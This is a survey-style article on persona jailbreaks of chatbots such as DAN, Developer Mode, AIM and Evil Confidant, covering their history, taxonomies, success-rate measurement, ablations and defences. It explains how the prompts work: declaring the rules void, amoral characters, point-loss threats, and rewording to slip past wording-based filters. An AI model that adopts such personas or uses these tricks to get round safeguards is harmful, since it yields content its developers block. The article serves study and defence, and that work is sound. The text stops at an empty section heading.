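# Evil-assistant and fictional-expert jailbreaks, and how they differ from "Do Anything Now" personas

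## What a character jailbreak is and how its success is measured

A language model is a program that continues text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model whose developer has trained it to answer as a helpful assistant and to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that aims to make the model produce content it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks work by giving the model a character to play. The best-known early one, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, told ChatGPT to act as a chatbot without restrictions. Later ones put an amoral assistant into a story, or invent an expert with some reason to share their knowledge. All of these characters are personas, in the broad sense of any identity a prompt asks a model to take on.

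### From text prediction to the Assistant

Modern chatbots are trained in two stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. People wrote most of that text, and each person writes fairly consistently. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. Working out who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict, so several researchers have proposed that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the many speakers in its data.

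*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. The same is true of continuing a politician's speech or an argument on a forum.

The second stage, post-training, trains the model to respond as the Assistant, the default helpful persona that most users meet. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the model's parameters so that the Assistant's turns come closer to what they want. They may use example conversations, human ratings of answers or a written specification of good behaviour. They also train the model to refuse harmful requests by reinforcing answers that decline and penalising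 answers that comply.

Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic, which develops Claude, argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character that pretraining had already made available. Some evidence from inside the models supports this view. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that marks Assistant-like behaviour in finished chatbots. When the researchers strengthened this pattern in models that had only been pretrained, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. The researchers also concluded that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant, which would help explain why a prompt can pull it away.

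Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is, and the public summary of Anthropic's *persona selection model* adds a worry that longer and heavier post-training may make future systems less persona-like. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on third-person stories about human characters and found that arbitrary quirks, such as bringing up crows after an unrelated trigger, passed to the Assistant. This finding also fits awkwardly with the account, because it is hard to see which ready-made character from pretraining would have such a quirk.

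### Why a trained refusal gives way

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the explanation of jailbreaks that most later work starts from. It defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt by submitting an altered version of that prompt, and it attributes the success of these attacks to two weaknesses in safety training.

One way a jailbreak can work is by exploiting competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Suppose a developer has taught a model never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel. A user asks it to play the murderer in the final chapter and to stay in character whatever happens. The model can't play the part well without confessing, which would break the developer's rule.

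The other is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have skills that its safety training didn't cover. If the developer taught the rule about the novel with plain English questions, a user might ask for the murderer's name in Morse code. The model answers because it knows enough Morse to understand the question but had no similar examples in its safety training.

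Role-play relies mainly on competing objectives. Wei and colleagues give DAN as an example. The prompt exploits instruction-following by giving many directions on how to play the character, and it exploits pretraining because text that begins in a character's voice tends to continue that way. Mismatched generalisation may contribute when the fiction is strange enough, though their analysis of DAN does not depend on it. They also argued that larger models would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the training goals. They tested GPT-4 and an early Claude, both long superseded, but this argument does not depend on which models they tested.

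The persona account predicts that the choice of character matters. Competing objectives alone would not predict much difference, because "play an angel" and "play a demon" are both just instructions. Lu and colleagues found that the two roles were about equally far from the Assistant in one model's internal activity, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. It is therefore useful to sort these jailbreaks by the character the model is told to play.

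### Three kinds of character

The most useful classification of jailbreak prompts comes from *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which collected 448 prompts from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and sites where users trade them. Three researchers each drafted a set of categories, and the team merged them. Two coders then labelled the prompts with a Cohen's kappa of 0.873, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team's web crawler dropped prompts with negative votes, so the collection leans towards those that forum users thought worked.

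Two of the five categories concern characters, and they contain 359 of the 448 prompts. The 218 "Virtual AI Simulation" prompts instruct the model to simulate an AI system, which may be the same model with higher privileges (superior mode), the same model with reversed behaviour (opposite mode) or a different, fictional AI (alternate model). The 141 "Role Play" prompts use defined personas, which have set traits or a manner of speech, or imagined scenarios, in which the model acts out a fictional situation. The other three categories are disguised intent, structured response and hybrid strategies.

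The do-anything persona, defined only by its lack of rules, belongs with the virtual AIs. "Developer Mode" is a clear example of superior mode. The fictional expert is a defined persona, usually inside an imagined scenario, although the scheme does not cover what a character knows. The evil assistant is harder to place because it is a fictional AI, which makes it an alternate model, but it also has a personality and often a plot around it. Yu and colleagues classify such mixtures as hybrid strategies, and their example is a fictional AI talking to its creator in a world without laws.

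*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) classifies these prompts differently. It puts the malicious expert, the criminal and the unfiltered AI in a single class of role-play, so an evil assistant and a fictional expert belong together. Prompts that declare a privileged mode, such as "Developer Mode", or tell the model that someone has already jailbroken it belong to a separate family called privilege escalation. Because the labels vary between studies, it is safer to compare the types on four questions.

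| | Do-anything persona | Evil-assistant character | Fictional-expert character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the model impersonate? | Itself, or another AI, without rules | An invented chatbot or confidant | An invented person with knowledge of a field |
| Why would that figure answer? | Nothing forbids it | Its stated nature is to help without morals | It has a reason within the fiction to share what it knows |
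| Does the prompt state the rule-breaking openly? | Yes, and it states little else | Yes, as a trait of the character | Not necessarily |
| Is the persona general or made for one subject? | General | General | Usually made for one subject |

The table excludes credential claims such as "I am a nurse" because they describe the user and don't give the model a role to play. Giarrusso and colleagues also classify appeals to authority as persuasion rather than role-play.

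### Counting successes

Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which a judge finds that the model gave an unsafe answer. The judge may be a person, a second language model or a few lines of code that search for phrases of refusal. Studies differ in how many tries they allow. In the common version that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out, a request counts as broken if any one of up to K answers passes the judge:

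ASR = requests with at least one successful answer in K tries ÷ all requests

An attack's measured success depends heavily on K, the number of tries allowed. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works on average once in a hundred tries therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90.

Yu and colleagues measured separately how often a prompt gets past refusal and how bad the worst answer is. They generated five answers to each combination of jailbreak prompt and harmful question, and human annotators scored every answer 0 for a refusal, 1 for a reply with no real information, 2 for a general answer and 3 for a detailed one.

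- Jailbreak Success Rate (JSR) is the share of all answers that score above a threshold T. The team set T at 0, so anything other than a refusal counts.
- Expected Maximum Harmfulness (EMH) takes the highest score for each question and averages those maxima over all the questions.

Suppose the five answers to one question score 0, 0, 3, 1 and 0. The maximum is 3, and two of the five answers score above zero, so the JSR is 0.4. With T at 1, the uninformative reply no longer counts and the JSR falls to 0.2. An ASR based only on whether any answer got past refusal would record this question as a complete success. If the model refuses a second question all five times, the ten answers together give an EMH of 1.5, a JSR of 0.2 (with T back at 0) and an ASR of 50%.

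Yu and colleagues set the threshold at zero because, they argue, a model that fails to decline a forbidden request has already broken its policy, and any engagement gives an attacker something to build on. This is a fair way to measure whether the model refused, but a poor way to measure harm, because a response that isn't a refusal may still contain nothing useful. The model may ramble, repeat the question, or, when playing a villain, boast at length about a crime without explaining how to commit it.

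*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared a simple search for refusal phrases with human ratings of 1,361 answers to prompts from 17 jailbreak methods. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the search scored the answers 0.484 higher on average than the human labellers did. Its ranking of the methods also ran somewhat opposite to theirs, with a rank correlation of −0.394, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 an exact reversal. The team found that this was partly because jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable, so the attacks that most reliably avoid a refusal can produce the worst answers.

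Their own judge first checks whether the model refused, and a refusal scores zero. Otherwise it rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, rescales both ratings from 0 to 1 and averages them. Its ranking of the methods had a correlation of 0.846 with the human ranking.

Automatic judges still disagree widely about whether a jailbreak has succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests each. Translating the requests into rarely used languages succeeded in 96.0% of cases by keyword search, but in only 2.7% by a judge that followed Souly and colleagues' criteria for usefulness. When the researchers read one model's final answers, they found that 31 of the 50 had only translated the request back into English. Wrapping the request in science fiction, which is closer to a character jailbreak, succeeded in 66% of cases by keyword search,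 37.3% by the usefulness criteria and 0% by a trained classifier. There are no human labels for these answers, so it is unclear which figure is most accurate. Automatic judges seem especially unreliable on fiction, though one attack on three small models is weak evidence for that.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) uses another set of answers, labelled by humans, to test six automated judges. The set contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to eight kinds of attack, some of them fictional scenarios, with all explicit refusals removed. Counting non-refusals would therefore score every answer as a success, but the human annotators judged only 73 (22%) successful. Judges that break the decision into parts agreed most closely with the annotators. The best of the six, JADES, splits a harmful question into sub-questions and scores each one. It wrongly passed 3.9% of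 the failed attacks. JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, was right in only 64.7% of the cases it marked as successes.

A crude judge can still be good enough for comparing models. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a keyword search gave higher success rates than a language-model judge across 79 models, but the two ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is consistent with the findings of Souly and colleagues, who ranked attacks rather than models. Empty answers inflate the success rates of some attacks far more than others, whereas the error may be spread more evenly when models are compared under the same attacks. Comparisons between DAN, evil assistants and fictional experts are comparisons of attacks, so they are exposed to the more uneven inflation.

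*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, which rules out comparing a best-of-many score with a single try, and the judge must track the behaviour in question. A success rate also needs a baseline, because a high rate could otherwise describe models that seldom refuse anything. Lu and colleagues reported that persona jailbreaks drew harmful answers from three open models in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they asked the questions without a persona. They also checked their automated judge against a person on 200 answers and found 91.6% agreement.

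## "Do Anything Now": the persona that only removes rules

### From a Reddit post to Developer Mode

The first DAN prompt appeared on Reddit in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its creator was a 22-year-old college student whom The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) identifies only as Walker. He had seen other users make the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl", and he wanted to find out how strict its restrictions were. Know Your Meme, a website about internet trends, dates the first guide to DAN to 15 December, though it credits a different user.

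According to *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023), Walker meant his version of ChatGPT to be neutral, while the forum was already full of deliberately "evil" ones. He thought ChatGPT's restrictions were also blocking material that probably didn't need blocking, so he created a second ChatGPT that didn't have to follow them. This took about an hour and a half of testing.

Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They suspected OpenAI was responsible. The company was updating ChatGPT's model every week and declined to comment on DAN. Other users changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results under version numbers. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* dates DAN 5.0 to 4 February 2023, and DAN 6.0 and "Simple DAN" to three days later. Some users kept the idea but renamed it PACO or Based.

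DAN 5.0 added a game in which the chatbot lost points for refusing and would supposedly cease to exist when they ran out. The game penalized the chatbot for leaving the role but gave the DAN character no reason of its own to tell anyone anything. The threat didn't always work. When Vice tried the role-play that month, ChatGPT agreed to be DAN but still declined, "even as DAN", to use the worst word it knew or reveal a government secret.

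Developer Mode, the best-known relative of DAN, replaces the alter ego with a claim that ChatGPT is running in a special mode with fewer limits. These prompts were usually longer because they added other tactics to this claim, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

Both types spread through sites that made them easy to find. One was Jailbreak Chat, which Alex Albert set up in early 2023 so that visitors could post jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked (Fortune, 2023). *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used the site's votes to estimate how the popularity of prompts changed during 2023 by simulating users' choices. In these estimates, one prompt after another became dominant. The simulation assumes that some users pick prompts in proportion to their votes and others follow whatever is gaining votes fastest, so the results don't show which prompts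 people actually typed.

DAN has very little character in any of its versions, with no past, profession, special knowledge or goals. Yu and colleagues observed that many DAN variants differ only in the name of the fictional AI and perform about equally well, as one would expect if the name were just a label for "no rules".

### What a year of shared prompts contained

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023; published at a security conference in 2024) is the most detailed record of DAN's first year. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' tags. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks (Fleiss' kappa of 0.925).

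Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising and sharing theirs for more than 100 days.

The study also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar text, not groups of people. The researchers counted the small edits needed to turn one prompt into another, linked prompts that were close enough, and used an algorithm to find densely linked groups. About nine in ten clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. The larger ones included "Basic", a DAN cluster, and "Advanced", a Developer Mode cluster.

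| | DAN ("Basic") | Developer Mode ("Advanced") |
|---|---|---|
| First and last seen in the data | 8 January to 11 October 2023 | 8 February to 15 November 2023 |
| Days between them | 276 | 280 |
| Accounts that shared a prompt | 39 | 40 |
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 426 | 934 |

Walker's post came several weeks before the first DAN prompt in this collection, so 276 days is an underestimate.

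To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest clusters. They combined each prompt with 30 questions in each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. A language model judged the answers, counting one as a success only if it addressed the question itself and didn't just describe the topic in general.

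| Model | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The first column matters because these models answered many of the "forbidden" questions without any jailbreak, as the policy also covered topics such as political lobbying and legal advice. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions when asked directly but only 89.6% with a jailbreak, because some personas were so narrow that they refused the questions as outside their role. Jailbreaks had a much clearer effect on questions about illegal activity, where GPT-3.5's answer rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7% on average and to 100% with the most effective prompt.

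The averages cover all 11 clusters, not just the do-anything personas. The best Developer Mode prompt succeeded in 99.4% of attempts on GPT-3.5, 98.9% on GPT-4, and 86.4% on Vicuna, its lowest rate.

Five prompts had attack success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest had been online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for all of that time. The main tests used the March 2023 versions of both models.

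The judge may also be unreliable. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same style of judging on 330 answers, apparently the same set that Mu used to compare judges. It marked none of the answers that human labellers counted as successes as successful. (The results list this judge as "DAN" after the title of the paper it comes from, not the type of attack.) The test used deliberately hard cases and GPT-4o mini as the judging model, so it doesn't show how far off the 2023 rates are, but it is a reason not to read much into small differences between them.

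### DAN against other characters

Early evidence doesn't show that a developed character works better than simply announcing that the rules are gone. Yu and colleagues, whose categories and measures appear in the previous section, tested their prompts on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Their Virtual AI Simulation category includes DAN and Developer Mode, and their Role Play category includes invented people and imagined situations. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations.

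| Category | Prompts | Average words | EMH (0 to 3) | JSR (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI Simulation | 218 | 359 (261) | 0.91 (1.32) | 0.27 (0.41) |
| Role Play | 141 | 253 (256) | 0.83 (1.28) | 0.24 (0.39) |
| Hybrid Strategies | 37 | 318 (204) | 0.95 (1.34) | 0.29 (0.42) |

The virtual AIs did slightly better than the role-play characters on both measures. They also led for each of the six kinds of harmful request, from hate speech to malware, though sometimes by only a hundredth of a point. The standard deviations are far larger than the gaps between the prompt categories, so a prompt's category is a poor predictor of how well it will work. Because the standard deviations measure how much individual results varied, they don't settle whether the small average lead is real.

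The virtual AI prompts averaged about 100 words more than the character prompts, which may account for some of their lead. Yu and colleagues found a weak but statistically significant correlation (0.21) between a prompt's length and its JSR, so length would account for only about 4% of the variation. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between length and success across their 55 prompts, which was not statistically significant.

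In this collection, characters were neither longer nor more effective than declarations of freedom, which needs explaining if later characters are more sophisticated. One possible explanation is that the categories are too broad. Role Play includes any character with a set manner, however crude, and Virtual AI Simulation includes fictional AIs with their own personalities, so the comparison isn't a clean test of DAN against a carefully written expert. The best individual prompts also came from different categories. Of the four that worked consistently across all three models, one was a virtual AI, one was role-play and two were hybrids. The most effective of the four was AIM, an amoral assistant inside a story.

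The two studies also report very different jailbreak success rates. The JSR of 0.27 from Yu's team is much lower than the 68.5% that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5, even though JSR counts every answer that isn't a refusal and Shen's definition of success was stricter. Shen's questions included many that the models would answer anyway, and the prompts came from the most popular clusters, whereas Yu's team sampled from a wider collection. The ranking within each study is more informative than a comparison between them.

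### Why a declared removal of rules is easy to catch

A do-anything persona works by stating, usually several times, that the model's rules no longer apply. People with harmless requests seldom have a reason to write this, so developers can use the statement to detect the jailbreak, whatever question follows. They can also train the model on examples in which a user says the rules are gone and the model still follows them. In terms of the competing objectives described earlier, the model has to learn to follow a user's instructions except those that cancel the developer's.

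The prompts were also public and repetitive, which helped OpenAI defend against them. OpenAI could read the forums where they were posted, and a defence against one DAN prompt was likely to cover others that differed mainly in name. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that jailbreakers were in effect helping OpenAI build its guardrails.

The history of GPT-3.5 shows how large the effect could be. Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three versions of the model from 2023:

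| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of 55 prompts | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The model seems to have become stricter about the jailbreak text, not just about the subjects of the questions, since its willingness to answer the plain questions hardly changed. To check this, the researchers took prompts that had stopped working and attached them to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is. The November version still refused. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard that recognised jailbreak prompts.

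Refusing to add 1 and 1 is strange but does fairly little harm, because someone who wants a sum can leave out the declaration. The same approach would do more harm if it filtered out role-play in general, because it would also block many legitimate users, including people writing ordinary fiction. Most jailbreak prompts in the collection were close in meaning to innocent prompts for games and stories, and Shen and colleagues warned that this would make the two hard to separate by meaning alone. The open claim about rules sets the do-anything persona apart.

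*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) gives a simple example of detecting jailbreaks by their wording. It generates rules for the software that security teams use to search their logs, and its rule for chatbots looks for phrases such as "DAN mode" and "developer mode". The expected false alarms come from security researchers and people discussing the history of jailbreaks. The rule also looks for the word "grandmother", presumably because of a well-known role-play about a dead relative. That word is a much less reliable sign of an attack, since people mention their grandmothers to chatbots for many reasons.

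Rewording a prompt can evade detection that relies on wording. When Shen and colleagues reworded the prompts, the average success rate on the November model rose from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the rate for the most effective prompt rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. The safeguard evidently relied on something close to the exact text. The average remained well below March's 68.5%, which suggests that the safeguard wasn't only matching phrases, although more determined rewording might have raised the average further. Some prompts from smaller clusters also worked without rewording, three of them more than 80% of the time.

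General-purpose moderation tools were much less effective. The researchers tried three on the March version of GPT-3.5. The best lowered the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points, and the others lowered it by 3.0 and 1.9.

### DAN-style prompts on later models

Newer models generally resist jailbreaks better. Huang and colleagues ran 11 attack methods against 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that the attacks succeeded less often on newer releases, most clearly within a single family. The methods range from hand-written prompts to automated searches and long conversations, so this is only indirect evidence about DAN.

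Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, tested DAN prompts on six open models released between September 2024 and March 2025. Three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and three were standard models from the same families. The tests used garak, a toolkit that sends a model a fixed set of attacks and scores the replies. Seventeen of its attacks were versions of DAN, and only full compliance counted as a success.

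The DAN prompts succeeded in 37.6% of attempts on the standard models and 41.5% on the reasoning models. Success rates varied much more between model families. They were about 26% for the two DeepSeek models, 26.1% and 31.3% for the two Qwen models, and 59.6% and 65.9% for the two models based on Llama. In each family the reasoning model had the higher rate, though for DeepSeek by only 0.2 points.

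Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models' own reasoning sometimes leads them to follow the role. This is possible, but the pairs differed in other ways. For instance, the Llama reasoning model was a smaller version that Nvidia had modified, and the standard Qwen model was specialized for code. A four-point gap is too small to attribute confidently to reasoning.

The DAN prompts may not have caused all of these successes either. In the same study, requests for malicious code succeeded in 84.4% of attempts on the standard models and 65.5% on the reasoning models. Models that comply this often may have answered some of the DAN test questions without the DAN prompt.

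Even so, these rates are well above the 10.3% that GPT-3.5 had reached by November 2023. The numbers are only roughly comparable because the questions, prompts and judges were different, but a model's release date alone doesn't establish that DAN will fail on it. Even a recognisable attack is blocked only if the developer has trained the model to refuse it or built a filter to catch it. The six models are also well behind the best models of 2026, and their results don't necessarily apply to closed services such as ChatGPT, whose operators can add filters around the model.

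A success on some DAN tests is also hard to interpret. The automated probe in *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* reports a success if the reply contains any of a few listed phrases, including an announcement that DAN mode is on and the word "explosive". It could therefore count a model as jailbroken when the model accepted the role but declined the request, as ChatGPT did for Vice in 2023, or when it replied that it won't help anyone make an explosive.

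## AIM and Evil Confidant: the evil assistant as a character

### A chatbot with a temperament

AIM stands for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian". The prompt sets up a conversation between a chatbot named AIM and Niccolò Machiavelli, the Renaissance political writer whose name has become a word for unscrupulous scheming. Machiavelli asks the questions and the language model writes AIM's replies. Evil Confidant, another popular prompt from 2023, is simpler because the model plays a remorseless confidant who answers the user directly.

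AIM and Evil Confidant each have a disposition, which DAN lacks. AIM answers because its character gives ruthless advice. If pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, this disposition could make the role easier to continue, since books contain many amoral advisers and very few chatbots with their rules switched off. AIM's story also has Machiavelli ask the harmful question, so the user is writing a scene instead of asking directly.

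The fiction gives AIM no special field of knowledge, though, and no reason to care about any particular question. AIM is still a chatbot that takes questions on any subject, and Machiavelli does little except ask whatever the user wants to know. AIM therefore fits partly into both the virtual AI and role-play classes that Yu and colleagues defined.

AIM and Evil Confidant were among the best-known jailbreak prompts of their time. In April 2023, Developer Mode had the most votes on Jailbreak Chat and AIM came second, while Evil Confidant had the highest "JB score", the site's other ranking. Salinas and Morstatter (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* that AIM had the most votes by late November, while Evil Confidant still had the highest JB score.

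### Success rates in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested all three in late April and early May 2023, including a second version of Developer Mode in which the model first rants about the request. They used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. They labelled the answers by hand and counted those that were harmful and on topic as successes.

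| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Evil Confidant as system prompt | 88% | 53% | not tested |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode with rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |

AIM was the most effective of these on GPT-4, succeeding on 24 of 32 requests, compared with 17 and 16 for the two Developer Modes. On a larger set of 317 requests, it succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude. The team ran only its three strongest attacks on the larger set, so Developer Mode has no comparable figure.

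Whether Evil Confidant worked on GPT-4 depended on where the instructions appeared. GPT-4 refused all 32 requests when the user assigned the role in an ordinary message. When the researchers put the same instructions in the system prompt, where a developer normally sets out how the chatbot should behave, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 17 of the 32. It must therefore have given more weight to instructions that appeared to come from a developer.

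The experiment can't show why AIM outperformed Evil Confidant. Both prompts combine role-play, instructions to be immoral and instructions about the form of the answer, so those general features don't explain the gap. AIM's story might, but the two prompts also differ in wording, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against one more than the other.

Claude resisted the characters almost completely. Wei and colleagues also asked each model one harmless question under each attack, with "unicorn" as the answer. Claude refused even this question under AIM and Evil Confidant, but answered it under both versions of Developer Mode. GPT-4 answered it under every attack, including Evil Confidant, where it had refused every harmful request. This one question suggests that GPT-4 judged the request, while Claude rejected the evil character. The researchers also cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude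 to refuse harmful role-play.

That training didn't protect Claude from other kinds of jailbreak. For each of the 32 requests, at least one attack in the study succeeded. All three models are long obsolete, so the table is useful as history and for comparing the characters.

### What happened when researchers took AIM apart

To find out why AIM was the most effective of their prompts, Yu and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing or changing one part of the prompt at a time and measuring the difference. They altered the characters' names, the statements that AIM is amoral, the statements that it never refuses, and a request for detailed answers.

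The names mattered least. Giving AIM an ordinary first name made little difference, as with DAN. Renaming Machiavelli weakened the prompt slightly more. Yu and colleagues suggest that his name implies indifference to morality, so the name may convey part of the character's disposition to the model.

Removing the statements of amorality cut the jailbreak success rate (JSR), the share of answers that weren't refusals, by almost half. Removing the statements about never refusing had a similar effect. The prompt stayed more effective when the researchers shortened these passages instead of deleting them. Removing the request for detail mostly made the worst answers less harmful, and had less effect on how often the model refused.

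So AIM relied on much the same thing as DAN, two open declarations that the speaker will ignore ethics and will answer everything. AIM expressed part of this as a character trait, but developers could still detect the wording or train a model against it. Removing either declaration didn't reduce the success rate to zero, possibly because the other remained. The study didn't report results with both removed.

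The researchers also never removed the conversation between the two characters, so the ablation can't show how much the story itself contributed. The ablation covered only one prompt and only requests for misinformation, which was the easiest or nearly the easiest content to obtain with every class of jailbreak in the study. The same parts of the prompt might matter more or less for requests that models refuse more firmly, such as requests for malware.

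### Ordinary questions under an evil persona

By the end of 2023, the most popular of these prompts had become so recognisable that GPT-3.5 often refused harmless tasks when a request included one. Salinas and Morstatter discovered this while studying whether adding a jailbreak changes how a language model labels hate speech. Researchers who use models for this labelling sometimes add one so that the model won't refuse to read the material.

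They gave four models 11 ordinary tasks with known answers, such as judging grammar, detecting sarcasm, answering questions about a passage and solving school maths problems. Each model made 11,000 predictions with each version of the prompt. The table shows the share of correct predictions, and its first column of figures is for the same request without a jailbreak. Unusable answers, such as refusals, don't count as correct.

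| | No jailbreak | AIM | Evil Confidant | Developer Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78.6% | 6.3% | 60.4% | 4.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.0% | 55.0% | 18.0% | 45.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.7% | 30.1% | 20.5% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.8% | 19.3% | 29.0% | 26.4% |

GPT-3.5's scores of 6.3% and 4.1% are almost useless as a measure of how well it could reason while playing AIM or using Developer Mode, because about 90% of its answers were invalid, mainly stock refusals. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had trained it to reject these particular jailbreaks. They used the November 2023 release, and Shen's team had found the same behaviour in that month's version, which refused to add 1 and 1.

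By contrast, GPT-3.5 refused less than 3% of the time with Evil Confidant, but it still got 18 percentage points fewer answers right. It had evidently not learned to reject evil assistants in general, since it rejected AIM but not Evil Confidant. The tasks were harmless, so these results don't show that Evil Confidant could still have obtained harmful content.

The drop in accuracy may partly come from the model staying in character. The role calls for deranged answers, so a model that follows it faithfully might label a glowing film review negative even though it could classify it correctly. Salinas and Morstatter also attribute the drop to this instruction. The reason makes little difference to someone who wants correct information, but it helps predict how other characters will affect accuracy. A prompt for a calm, competent villain wouldn't give the model the same reason to answer incorrectly.

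The Llama models don't follow a single pattern either. Under AIM, larger versions gave fewer invalid answers, and the 70B model came within 10 points of its normal accuracy. Under Evil Confidant, larger versions gave more invalid answers, and accuracy fell. The loss of accuracy from an evil persona therefore varies between models. The tasks all had short answers that a program could check, so they don't directly measure the long explanations that a jailbreaker usually wants.

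### Harmful answers that don't help

The 2023 success rates don't measure the quality of the answers. Wei and colleagues didn't grade it, though they remarked that jailbroken answers often looked informative and accurate. Souly and colleagues were more sceptical. They tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had reportedly succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4. GPT-4 responded to a request about explosives, but its full answers were little more than advice to plan, gather materials and test the result.

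An ordinary jailbreak test doesn't show whether a poor answer comes from the model holding back or from the jailbreak confusing it. Souly and colleagues therefore ran two experiments that removed refusal as a factor. Both used 37 jailbreak methods, some from Jailbreak Chat.

In one, they sent harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained to drop its safety restrictions. Dolphin would answer without a jailbreak, so any difference between jailbreaks should reflect their effect on its ability. In the other, they used the jailbreaks to ask GPT-4o 171 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of general knowledge, which were harmless and gave it no reason to refuse.

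The methods that best got past refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce worse answers from Dolphin and lower test scores from GPT-4o. This trend covers all 37 methods, many of which don't involve characters. The researchers noticed the decline especially when a jailbreak disguised the request with an unusual encoding, which gives the model extra work. Playing a role in a story seems less demanding, so the trend may overstate how much AIM worsens a model's answers.

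Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss in another way. They trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as maths and biology, then used eight jailbreaks to make them answer. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could check whether replies were correct instead of judging how useful they sounded. Every jailbreak got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, a loss they called the "jailbreak tax".

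The two approaches can give very different results. Souly's team rated PAIR, which uses a second language model to keep rewriting a request, among the most effective attacks they tested. In Nikolić's experiments, PAIR was among the attacks that reduced the model's usefulness by over 90%. One likely reason is that Souly's judge scores an answer for being specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Rewriting can also change the meaning of the request, so the model gives a good answer to a different question.

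### Stronger models lose less

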